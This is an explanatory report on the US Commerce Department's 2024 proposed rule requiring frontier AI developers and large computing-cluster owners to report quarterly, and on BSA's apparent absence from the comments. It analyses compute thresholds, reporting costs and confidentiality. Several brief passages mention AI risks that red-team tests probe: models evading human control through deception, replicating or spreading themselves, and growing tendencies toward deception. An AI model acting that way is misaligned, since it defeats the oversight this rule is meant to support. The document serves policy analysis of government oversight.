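# BSA's comments on the 2024 US proposal to make frontier AI developers report to the government

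## The proposed rule and BSA's filing

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys the defense industrial base, proposed a reporting rule for frontier AI. Developers of the largest AI models and holders of the largest computing clusters would have to tell the government every quarter what they were building, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. The public had until 11 October to comment. BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association of business software companies, had an interest in the outcome because OpenAI had joined it earlier that year. The public evidence of BSA's views on this kind of regulation comes from other filings it made around the same time.

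### Why Commerce wanted the reports

The proposal grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These are broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the same section, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

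Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, which is the starting point of the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. Biden relied instead on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute meant to keep American industry able to supply the national defense. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, that section 705 of the DPA lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The President can require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The power expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense, which the statute defines to include energy production, homeland security, space and aid to foreign critical infrastructure. An earlier executive order had delegated the power to Commerce, which had delegated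 it to BIS.

BIS regularly used its DPA authority to collect information from companies. At the request of the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies, it surveys industrial sectors that matter to defense, mostly about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. The AI rule would have gone further than a normal survey by requiring companies to report every quarter for as long as they stayed above the thresholds, and to include the results of safety tests. The DPA's wording leaves room for this because it covers whatever information is "necessary or appropriate" to administering the act. Still, a count of developers and clusters is more clearly connected to defense supply than a company's test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, and BIS had to argue at more length for collecting the test results.

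On 26 January 2024, before any rule was in place, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Such a survey reaches only the companies an agency already knows about. The rule would have required companies to come forward themselves and to keep reporting over time. Those that had answered the survey in full would have had to report only additions and changes. BIS did not name the recipients in the notice or describe their answers.

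### How the reporting would have worked

Each quarter, a company would have emailed BIS a notice of its "applicable activities", meaning training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations and the acquisition or development of a computing cluster above a set speed. The notice had to include activities planned for the next six months, so BIS would have learned of a large training run before it began. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company had to answer by a fixed deadline. BIS could return incomplete answers for correction and ask follow-up questions about unclear ones. A company with no more applicable activities would have sent a short statement saying so, and could have stopped sending these statements after seven such quarters in a row.

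The substance therefore lay in the questions, and BIS fixed only part of their content in advance. They had to cover:

- current and planned work on training dual-use foundation models, with the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process;
- who owned and possessed the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find flaws or dangerous abilities in a system, and what the company had done in response;
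- other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns.

BIS took these subjects from the executive order but reserved the right to ask about others, and a company would have received the questions and instructions only after sending its notice. The required subjects all concern models, so a data center operator that trained none would have had little to say about most of them. Biden's order required such operators to report location and computing power, but the list includes neither. BIS would have had to ask for them under its general power to add questions.

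### The defense reasons

BIS justified the proposed rule by citing the defense industry's need for AI. It wrote that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI models to improve maneuverability and accuracy, makers of satellites and radar used them to separate signals from noise, and cybersecurity companies used them to detect attacks faster. Dual-use foundation models could extend all of these abilities, it said, and other countries were working to build them into their own forces. BIS argued that the government therefore needed to know how many US companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so, and what the models were like. It could then decide whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model.

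BIS wanted to ask about training methods and safety tests because a weapon or vehicle that runs on an unpredictable model can injure or kill people, and because the military cannot use an unreliable product where the margin for error is small. Knowing how developers trained their models to respond to different inputs, and how they tested them, would let the government judge how far the defense industry could use each one. BIS gave a similar reason for the cybersecurity questions. Hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model, and the government could not rely on one without knowing how well it would withstand attack. BIS gave no separate reason for asking who owned the weights.

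For red-team results BIS turned from the models that the United States might use to the models that others might use against it. Foreign adversaries or non-state groups could employ them to develop weapons. The notice therefore mentions tests of whether a model:

- lowers the barrier to making or using biological weapons;
- finds software vulnerabilities and develops ways to exploit them;
- uses software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
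- can replicate or spread itself.

The results would help the government decide whether to invest in countermeasures and whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

Much of this reasoning concerns the government as a customer, which can normally ask a supplier for test results in a contract, without a general reporting duty. However, contracts cover only companies that want to sell to the government, and usually only once they have a product to sell. Through contracts alone, the government would not learn about a dangerous ability in a model that its developer never offered to the military, or about a large training run six months away. Misuse by adversaries is therefore a stronger reason for the rule than procurement, although the notice gives procurement more space.

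The proposed rule would not have stopped a company from building a model, since it required no license, no approval before training and no safety standard that a model must pass. A developer whose red team found a serious danger would have had to disclose the finding when BIS asked, but the rule would not have prevented the developer from releasing the model. Dorsey & Whitney (2024), a law firm, made the same point for its clients and warned that the information collected could lead to further regulation of AI activities across borders. The warning was reasonable, because BIS would have received the reports and also wrote US export controls.

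### BSA's stake and the missing filing

BSA describes itself as the leading advocate for the global software industry. According to its list of press releases, BSA announced OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, as new members in 2024. Cisco, Intel, SAP, Databricks and Palo Alto Networks are among the companies that joined earlier. BSA renamed itself the Business Software Alliance after the 2024 election.

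The proposal would have affected these companies differently. When BIS published it, the agency estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less computing power than the threshold for models. Most sellers of business software would have had nothing to report. OpenAI was the member most clearly affected, more because of the models it planned to train than those it had already released. It would likely have had to tell BIS about training runs in advance, how it protected its model weights, and what it had found about its models' capabilities. Members that built products on other companies' models had a less direct interest in what their suppliers disclosed and in whether the reporting duty would later extend beyond a handful of developers. BIS expected the number of companies above the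 thresholds to grow, though it said that updating the thresholds might limit the growth.

No copy of a BSA comment on this rule has been found. BSA's list of its policy filings, as of August 2026, has no title that matches the rule, and neither does its page of documents dated 12 to 17 October 2024, just after the deadline. BSA may still have sent BIS a letter that it never posted, and the place to look for one is the rule's public docket, BIS-2024-0047. The date, signatory, length and requests of any such letter are unknown, as is whether BSA supported the rule, opposed it or wanted changes.

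On 15 October 2024, four days after comments on the AI rule were due, BSA (2024) filed comments with BIS on a proposal about military end users. These are easy to mistake for its comments on the AI rule, but the military proposal concerned export controls based on who receives a product and what they do with it, not quarterly reports from AI developers.

The absence is a little surprising, because BSA answered several other consultations from Biden's order. Its list includes two sets of comments on the work the order assigned to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) under sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11. BSA also wrote three letters in 2024 about California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. It was clearly following the subject, so it either chose not to comment on this rule or commented without adding the filing to its list.

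### What BSA told the government in the same year

The nearest substitute is a filing on cloud computing that BSA (2024) made on 25 April 2024, five months before BIS proposed the reporting rule. It addressed another BIS proposal, which would have made companies that rent out computing infrastructure verify the identity of their foreign customers. Part of that proposal's purpose was to carry out Executive Order 14110, the order behind the reporting rule, and the two proposals raised some of the same concerns.

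BIS received nearly 500 comments on that proposal. According to Friedman (2024), in *BSA Submits Comments on Commerce's Rulemaking, Addresses Foreign Ownership*, BSA asked BIS to narrow the proposal to focus more closely on foreign ownership and to reduce the costs for infrastructure providers. The request about costs shows that BSA was speaking for data center operators as well as software companies. The reporting rule would have applied to the largest of these companies through its provision on clusters.

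The April filing is good evidence of how BSA approached a burdensome rule from BIS, but weak evidence of what it would have asked for in the reporting rule. The two proposals differed too much to assume that BSA wanted this one to be narrower and cheaper too. Cloud providers would have checked customers' identities routinely, one customer after another. Quarterly reports would have been required from at most 15 companies, BIS estimated, and those companies had more reason to worry about keeping the information secret than about the cost of reporting it.

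BSA's filing of 6 September 2024 is closer in subject to the reporting rule. It comments on *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up within NIST to work on the risks of advanced AI (BSA, 2024). The guidance covered the same class of models as the rule and addressed the same fear that people would use them to cause harm, but it was voluntary. BSA sent its comments five days before BIS published the rule, so they cannot be a response to it.

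A BSA press headline from the second half of 2024, "BSA Raises Concerns Over AI Incident Reporting Language in Draft Guidance", may hint at what those comments contained. The headline does not name the guidance, but the Safety Institute's draft is a likely candidate. If so, BSA was already uneasy about one form of reporting to the government before BIS proposed another. But reporting an incident after it happens differs from reporting training plans every quarter, and a company could object to one and accept the other.

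On 18 December 2023, BSA (2023) wrote about new export controls on advanced chips and supercomputers to Thea D. Rozman Kendler, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce who would sign the AI proposal nine months later. According to a press headline that BSA listed soon afterwards, BSA and other industry groups said Commerce's export controls hurt US technology leadership. Unlike those controls, the reporting rule would not have restricted sales, but the dispute gave BSA's members a reason to ask what BIS might later do with the information it gathered.

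## Which models, clusters and companies would have to report

The threshold for training runs was 10^26 operations. For computing clusters it was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, and anyone who acquired, developed or came into possession of such a cluster would have to report. BIS invited comments on both numbers. Without a BSA comment on the rule, nobody can say what BSA thought of the thresholds or whether it raised any of the wording problems discussed below.

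The closest guide to BSA's position is its *Comments on Department of Commerce Request for Comments on Proposed Rule* (2024), an April filing on identity checks for foreign cloud customers. BSA wanted that proposal's duties aimed at the most capable models and a clearer definition of the cloud products covered. Both concerns are relevant to the reporting rule, which covered a broad range of models and was vague about rented hardware.

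### Any model, or only dangerous ones?

In its Federal Register introduction to the rule, BIS said it intended the requirements to apply to dual-use foundation models that meet technical conditions. Under that description, a model would need both dangerous potential and a large training run. The binding text, section 702.7(a)(1)(i), includes only the size condition, covering "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations.

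The difference matters because the definition of a dual-use foundation model is hard to meet. BIS's examples of the dangerous tasks are helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the search for software flaws to support powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition covers a model even if its developer adds safeguards meant to block dangerous uses.

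A model's risk does not affect whether a company must send a notice. A company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a weather-forecasting model would have to notify BIS, even if the model posed no serious risk. BIS would then have to ask it about dual-use foundation models, and the company could presumably answer that it had none. A developer that produced a dangerous model with half as many operations would not have to notify BIS of that training run.

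BIS could have matched the text to its stated intention by adding "dual-use foundation" to the trigger. But the rule also covered planned training runs, and a developer cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. Under the narrower wording, each company would have had to predict whether its model would be dangerous, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have predicted that it would be harmless. Developers can estimate the number of operations in advance, so the broad wording is easier to defend than it first appears, as long as companies with plainly harmless models can give short answers.

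The threshold limited the duty to report to the very largest training runs, so the proposal fits BSA's April request more closely than the words "any AI model" suggest. The executive order had set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, but BIS left those models to a separate survey.

### What counts as training

Many business software companies fine-tune another company's model instead of building a large one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of data to suit a particular task. The rule defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and lists fine-tuning as an example. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model therefore conducts training runs under the rule.

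Whether it must report depends on which operations it has to count. The text refers to conducting a training run that uses more than 10^26 operations, and the natural reading is that a company counts only the operations in its own run. These would be far too few. The rule counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and a common estimate of training compute uses the same convention. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore:

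training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning all 100 billion parameters of a model on one billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/100,000 of the threshold. A company would need to fine-tune that model on about 170 trillion tokens to cross the threshold through fine-tuning alone.

If the company must also count the operations that the original developer used, however, even a customer's smallest adjustment to a model that had already passed 10^26 operations would trigger a report. The text does not expressly exclude this reading, but it is hard to reconcile with BIS's expectation that only a small number of companies would have to report. A sentence saying that companies need not count training done by others would have removed the ambiguity, and BSA's members that build on other companies' models had an obvious reason to ask for one.

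The rule leaves unclear how developers of the largest models should add up the computation they use in training. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and 4 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own outputs. The total, 1.2 × 10^26, is above the threshold, but neither stage exceeds it alone. Because the rule defines a training run as "any process" of learning, the developer could argue that these were two runs and that it did not have to report either. BIS surely wanted reports on such models, and it could have closed the gap by requiring developers to add together all their training of the same model.

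Other parts of the count are uncertain too. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and the text does not specify whether the operations used to write that data count toward the second model's training. In its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, asked for consistent guidance on how to measure and report computing power. The request was reasonable, because two companies could do the same work, count it differently and reach opposite conclusions about whether they had to report.

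### How large a cluster is

The cluster threshold concerns speed, while the model threshold concerns total work. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would complete 10^26 operations in:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

No real cluster sustains its theoretical peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the peak, the same training run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covers hardware that can train a reportable model in about a month. A cluster half as fast would be too small to report, but a developer could still use it to train a reportable model in about 58 days. BIS would then learn of the project because the model itself would have to be reported.

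The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on numerical precision, which is how many binary digits (bits) a chip uses to store each number. Chips work faster at lower precision. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip in 2024, has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them. The H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so about 50,000 would be enough. Its faster form of 32-bit arithmetic runs at about half the 16-bit speed, so a cluster would need about 200,000.

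The rule refers only to "integer or floating-point operations" and does not specify their precision. Companies would have to work from the words "theoretical maximum" and "for AI training", which together suggest the fastest arithmetic that someone could use to train a model. On that reading, the owner of 60,000 H100s would have to report if 8-bit training is practical. An owner who assumed 16-bit arithmetic would conclude that the same cluster was well below the threshold.

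BIS settled a similar question by excluding sparsity, a technique in which a chip skips calculations that involve zeros. Chipmakers often advertise speeds that assume sparsity, and for the H100 these are double the ordinary figures. The exclusion shows that BIS knew how much the method of measurement could matter, so it is harder to explain why it didn't specify a precision.

Under the rule, a group of machines that is fast enough counts as a cluster only if links faster than 300 gigabits per second join them, directly or through other machines in the group. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out that Biden's order had set this figure at 100, so BIS was proposing to exclude clusters with slower connections. But BIS widened the definition in one respect, by dropping the order's requirement that the machines be in a single data center. Machines in two neighboring buildings with a fast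 enough link might therefore count as one cluster. The proposed text still refers to "data center networking", though, and an operator could argue that this doesn't include a cable between buildings.

### Who has a rented cluster

One company may own a cluster's chips, another may run the building, and a third may rent all the machines for a year to train its models. The rule applies to whoever acquires, develops or comes into possession of the cluster, but it does not define possession.

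A cloud provider that builds a cluster for its customers has developed it, and probably acquired it as well. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the proposed rule, supports this reading because it describes a duty on leading AI developers and cloud providers. It is less clear whether a customer possesses the cluster. Someone who rents a few machines for an afternoon does not possess it in any ordinary sense, but a developer with exclusive use of all the machines for a year might.

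If both the provider and the customer had to report a cluster, BIS could count the same hardware twice and overstate the country's computing power, which the survey was meant to measure. If only the customer had to report, BIS would miss clusters rented to foreign companies, because the rule did not cover those companies. The simplest solution would be to make the provider report the cluster and the customer report its training runs, because the customer may not know the cluster's location or full capacity, and the provider may not know what the customer is training.

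The rule does not resolve a related case that Dorsey & Whitney raised, in which a US company lets a non-US person use a cluster that the company may or may not possess. It defines "knowledge" as the export regulations do but never uses the word in the duties themselves, so a provider could not tell whether its obligations depended on what it knew about a customer's work. BSA's April request for a clearer definition of cloud products came from a similar concern about which services a rule covers. That request is the best reason to think BSA would have wanted this part of the text changed, although the two proposals used different terms.

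The proposed rule was also unclear about whether companies had to report clusters they already owned. Biden's order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster. The proposed text says "coming into possession", so a company that had owned its cluster for years could argue that it had nothing to report. But BIS's introduction says that companies that "have developed" such clusters would have to submit information. In its *Response to RIN 0694-AJ55* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, asked whether models or clusters in continuous use required ongoing reports. For clusters, the rule's text and BIS's introduction suggest different answers.

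Chaudhry (2024) went further in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The comment proposed that BIS set up a registry of chips to track large concentrations of computing hardware. If the registry followed the chips themselves, BIS would depend less on deciding which company possessed a cluster. But a registry would take much more work than a quarterly notice from a few companies, and BIS would need some way to keep it accurate as chips changed hands.

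### Which companies count as American

The proposal would have required reports from "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, any individual located in the United States, and any organization formed under US law, including its foreign branches. Nonprofits and universities that crossed a threshold would have had to report like any company.

The definition covers a US company's foreign branches, which are part of the company, but does not mention foreign subsidiaries, which are separate organizations. If an Irish subsidiary bought a large cluster, BIS would have had to show that the US parent had itself acquired, developed or come into possession of it. A foreign company that ran a cluster in Texas without forming a US company would also fall outside the definition as an organization. Steptoe, another law firm, likewise read the definition as leaving some entities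 out.

The definition of a "covered U.S. person" is oddly broad for individuals. It includes an engineer in California who conducts a large training run for a foreign employer, and on a literal reading that engineer would have to notify BIS personally. BIS probably did not intend this, since its estimate of who would be affected includes only companies. But the wording left it unclear whether employees of foreign developers would have to report, which BIS could easily have clarified.

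### Whether computing power is the right test

All these problems concern the use of computing power to decide who reports. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) urged BIS to instead use performance-based thresholds that change over time, in line with draft guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

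The case for this is strong when the purpose is to find dangerous models, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better training methods and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more dangerous models each year. It also covers large models that have no dangerous abilities.

However, developers can't test a model's performance until the model exists. BIS wanted to know about training runs before they began, and computing power is one of the few things a developer can state in advance. Computing power is also easier to check, because there are records of which chips ran and for how long, while a test score depends on who chose the test and how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities.

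Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, suggested keeping the regular notices and adding a duty to report, within five days, any major improvement in capabilities that posed an imminent security risk. This duty would cover sudden advances that a count of operations does not reveal, though BIS would have to rely on developers to recognize them and decide which were major.

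The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the rule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* and urged Congress to authorize it. The group worried that people could use AI to develop new pathogens, and that tendencies toward deception would become more dangerous as AI systems acted more independently. For supporters with these concerns about what models can do, computing power is a useful criterion for reporting only as long as it tracks ability reasonably well.

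Biden's order required Commerce to update the thresholds, which makes 10^26 easier to accept as a temporary measure. But it is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. BIS suggested that updates might limit the number of companies that have to report, which implies raising the threshold as large training runs become common. If smaller runs can produce equally dangerous models, the threshold should fall. BIS did not say how it would choose between limiting the number of companies and continuing to cover equally dangerous models.

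### How many companies

BIS described the zero to 15 companies in its estimate as well-resourced technology companies, but it did not list them or give separate figures for models and clusters. The range included zero, so BIS was evidently unsure whether any company yet had to report. It cited *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), a survey by Rahman, Owen and You at the research group Epoch AI, for its statement that few or no existing models reached 10^26 operations. It cited no source for clusters.

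The estimate also left out companies that planned to exceed the thresholds but had not yet done so, such as a developer preparing its first training run of that size. The rule would have required these companies to report too.

The number of companies covered was bound to grow if the thresholds stayed the same, because each generation of chips is faster than the last. A company using chips two and a half times as fast as the H100 would need about 40,000 of them to reach the cluster threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 100,000 H100s. BIS's estimate is for September 2024 and doesn't show how many companies the same thresholds would cover in 2026.

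## How often to report, at what cost, and who sees the data

The proposed rule raised two concerns for companies above either threshold. The first was the work of preparing notices, answering questions and correcting mistakes. The second was confidentiality, since harm could follow if a report leaked or BIS passed it on. It is unknown what, if anything, BSA told BIS about either concern.

BSA's views on two related proposals partly suggest how it might see the burden of reporting. In April 2024, BSA wanted BIS to reduce the cost of its proposed identity checks for cloud providers. Mitchell (2024) reported in *BSA Raises Concerns Over AI Incident Reporting Language in Draft Guidance* that BSA, in its September comments to NIST, questioned who would know that an AI incident had happened, how to define one, and where companies should report it. BSA also pointed to overlap with the reports that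 companies already make on cybersecurity, privacy and critical infrastructure. Quarterly reports could create the same overlap if a company had to describe one security failure to several agencies. There is no comparable evidence of BSA's views on confidentiality.

### The reporting calendar

Notices were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. A notice of any applicable activity led to further deadlines, all in calendar days: 30 to answer BIS's questions, 14 to correct an incomplete filing and seven to answer requests for clarification. A company planning a large training run for September might have had this calendar:

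| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April | The company emails its notice, covering plans up to 15 October |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
| 31 May | Answers are due |
| 10 June | BIS finds the answers incomplete and demands a correction |
| 24 June | The correction is due |
| 15 July | The next notice is due, covering plans up to 15 January |

The company would have been working to a BIS deadline for 44 of the 91 days between notices. It would then have had three weeks before the July notice, which would have to include the September run again because the run had not yet happened. But if BIS rejected the correction on 1 July, a second correction would be due on 15 July, the same day as the new notice. The rule did not limit how often BIS could return a filing or set a deadline for BIS to send its questions.

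The text mentions extensions only for the seven-day clarifications. BIS might have granted more time for the main answers, but a company could not count on it. Missing a deadline could have serious consequences, because the rule carried potential civil and criminal penalties, according to Bullock (2024) in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization.

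A company that last notified BIS of activity on 15 April 2025 would have sent its seven statements of no activity from July 2025 to January 2027. These would have taken almost no work and would have let BIS tell a company that had stopped its activity from one that had forgotten to report.

Like SIIA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), asked whether a company that reported a cluster once and kept running it would have to report it again. CCIA wanted such companies to be able to confirm continued operation without repeating the details. In its Federal Register introduction, BIS promised a similar option, a "simple notification" for companies with no changes since their last report. But the proposed regulation allows a short statement only from companies with no applicable activities.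 BIS could have met CCIA's request by including its promise in the binding text.

### The 5,000-hour estimate

BIS estimated that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. That is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or 83 hours a quarter, roughly two weeks' work for one person. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber each did this calculation and objected that the result was too low.

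The Chamber gave the most specific reason, saying that a company would need help from its lawyers and from the staff who run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them, and forecast customers' demand for computing. If five such teams shared 83 hours equally, each would have about two working days a quarter for the notice, the answers and any corrections. That might be enough to update an existing report, but it seems too little for a first report on several models.

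However, the Chamber was wrong to call 333 hours the maximum that BIS expected. That figure is the lowest average, because it divides BIS's total of 5,000 hours by 15 companies, the highest number in its estimate. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours each. BIS's range also included zero companies, which is inconsistent with a total of 5,000 hours. BIS did not explain whether "new respondents" included companies that had already answered its January 2024 survey.

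BIS published no calculation behind the total and did not separate notices from answers, models from clusters, or a company's first report from later updates. It could not have known the full workload because it had not finalized the questions companies would answer. Federal agencies need clearance from the Office of Management and Budget before they collect information from the public, and BIS planned to use the clearance it already had for industrial surveys. It saw no need to change the overall burden estimate for that clearance, so the public had little to check.

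None of the trade associations offered a better estimate of the hours required. CCIA and SIIA relied on their members' experience, and the Chamber relied on a survey of its members. Companies that had completed the January survey could have said how long it took, which would have been more useful than repeating that BIS was wrong.

The Center for AI Policy argued that compliance would cost very little compared with developing large models or running computing clusters. Rough arithmetic supports this. If a company spent 3,330 hours a year on its reports, ten times BIS's figure, at $200 an hour, it would pay $666,000. A training run of 10^26 operations on H100 chips, at 40% of their 16-bit peak, takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A year of reports would therefore cost about 0.5% as much as the training run.

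The better objection is that the reports would take up the time of the few people at a company who can explain its red-team results properly, and BIS's questions might arrive while they were preparing a model for release. Bullock described the work as sending "an e-mail or two" every few months, which fairly describes sending the notices but not answering the questions that followed.

### Quarterly, twice a year or once a year

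CCIA and SIIA asked BIS to require reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted only annual reports. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for two reports a year and more time to answer questions. These requests were about the workload, and none of the three associations asked BIS in these comments to abandon mandatory reporting. Bullock also found no fundamental objection to it in the comments from leading AI developers.

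CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer BIS's questions. In the calendar above, this would move the deadline from 31 May to 30 June, and any correction would probably still be unfinished when the July notice was due, so the longer deadline makes more sense with reports twice a year than with quarterly ones.

CCIA and SIIA argued that BIS would struggle with the volume too. Fifteen companies reporting quarterly would produce 60 rounds of notices, answers and follow-up questions a year, compared with 30 if they reported twice a year. SIIA feared that so much material would make the information less useful. The concern is reasonable, though the volume depends at least as much on how many questions BIS asks as on how often it asks them.

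With less frequent notices, BIS would have been more likely to learn of a training run only after it was over. If companies filed every six months, each notice would cover plans up to the date of the next. But a company that decided in May to start a run in June could finish it in September and first report it on 15 October. With quarterly notices, BIS would have learned of the run in July.

Annual notices would have left a much larger gap. A notice sent on 15 April would cover plans only up to 15 October, so BIS would have no advance warning of anything planned for the following six months. BIS could have asked for 12 months of plans, but companies' plans become less reliable the further ahead they extend. The Chamber's short letter does not address this problem, which makes its proposal the weakest of the three.

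In its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggested basing the reporting frequency on how long large training runs usually take. This is a better principle than choosing a convenient interval, but it could lead to very frequent reports. A cluster at the reporting threshold can complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, so even with quarterly notices, a run could start and finish between reports.

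MIRI also proposed extra reports on significant unanticipated developments. If these covered sudden changes of plan, BIS could have accepted routine notices twice a year without losing much. Companies would have done about half the routine work, and BIS would have heard about an unplanned run sooner than under its own quarterly schedule.

### What the reports should contain

Some commenters thought BIS was asking for too little. Chaudhry, writing for the Future of Life Institute, wanted each company's first report to summarize all its earlier applicable activities and the safety and security measures already in place, and later reports to describe changes. Without this background, BIS might learn about a new training run but not about the precautions the company had developed over previous ones.

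BIS's proposal was inconsistent about whether companies had to report past activities. BIS wrote in the introduction that companies would report what they had done during the quarter as well as what they planned, but the proposed rule's paragraph on notices expressly required them to identify only planned activities. A training run that a company planned and finished between notices might be missing from the next one, unless BIS read the general duty to report broadly. Chaudhry's proposal would have removed this uncertainty, at least for the first report.

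Chaudhry also asked that companies tell BIS about unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them and report red-team tests in much more detail. BIS would receive anonymous profiles of the testers, including their expertise and any financial ties to the developer. A finding that a model gives no useful help with biological weapons is stronger evidence if biologists ran the test than if general software testers did.

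The most demanding request was for raw data, including unusual results that a company might leave out of its summary. If testers tried 100 times to get help with a dangerous task and the model gave only one workable answer, the average score would look reassuring, although one success may be all an attacker needs. But raw results could include that answer, so collecting them would create a new way for it to leak. Chaudhry suggested that companies unable to share raw data should at least report the range and distribution of their results. For most tests this would be the better rule, because BIS would see that a rare success had occurred without having to store the answer.

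Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel through which employees could report risks directly to BIS, in case a company's official answers left out something important. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, similarly recommended a voluntary channel for staff and third parties in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. Such a channel would add little to companies' routine work and would help BIS check what they told it.

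Industry commenters were more concerned about the questions. Bullock reported that OpenAI, a BSA member, asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. CCIA wanted BIS to develop a standard questionnaire through open consultation. SIIA asked for room to explain answers, because developers often also put safeguards in the applications built on a model, and a question about the model alone would miss those safeguards. BIS could have satisfied all three by asking every company the same questions and letting companies explain their answers.

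SIIA's letter also refers to a set of benchmarks that BIS's survey collected to measure models' general performance. SIIA warns that benchmarks are imperfect, go out of date and can be gamed. If BIS kept changing them to keep up, companies would have to run new tests as well as fill in a form, and the 5,000-hour estimate may not have included that testing.

### What the law protects

BIS promised to treat everything companies submitted as confidential under 15 CFR 702.3, part of its existing regulations on industrial surveys. BIS wrote that this section would give the reports all the protections of section 705(d) of the DPA. According to BIS, section 705(d) prohibits publishing or disclosing the information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

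The exception depends on the needs of national defense, regardless of how much disclosure would hurt the company. For instance, if red-team results showed that a widely used model could help attackers disable power stations, the President might decide that the stations' operators needed to know. BIS's summary does not mention any duty to warn the company first or hear its objections. Such a decision would probably be rare, but a company could not rule it out when it sent its answers.

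CCIA and the Chamber also wanted protection from requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether the reports would be exempt. FOIA already exempts confidential business information and information that another statute requires an agency to withhold, so BIS could probably have refused to release the reports. BIS could not create a new exemption by regulation, but it could easily have stated that it intended to use the existing ones.

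Sharing the data within the government is harder to settle. The Defense Department would need to see some of the findings for them to influence what it buys. The Center for AI Policy suggested regular meetings between BIS and the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. BIS did not explain whether giving that office a company's answers would count as disclosure, which other agencies could see them, or what security rules would apply to their copies.

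A promise of secrecy also does not limit what BIS itself may do with the information, such as designing new export controls. OpenAI asked BIS to use the reports only to ensure and verify that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. That would have limited BIS, although the wording is broad enough that people could disagree about which uses it allows. MIRI recommended several levels of confidentiality, to reconcile security with the need to share information. For example, BIS could have let many agencies see the total number of large clusters but only a few officials see a particular developer's weaknesses.

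### Email, storage and theft

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, but under the proposed rule companies would have sent their notices to an ordinary BIS email address. The rule did not require them to email their red-team results, because BIS would later specify how to submit detailed answers. Still, a notice alone could reveal a large training run or a new cluster six months ahead, which competitors and foreign governments would want to know.

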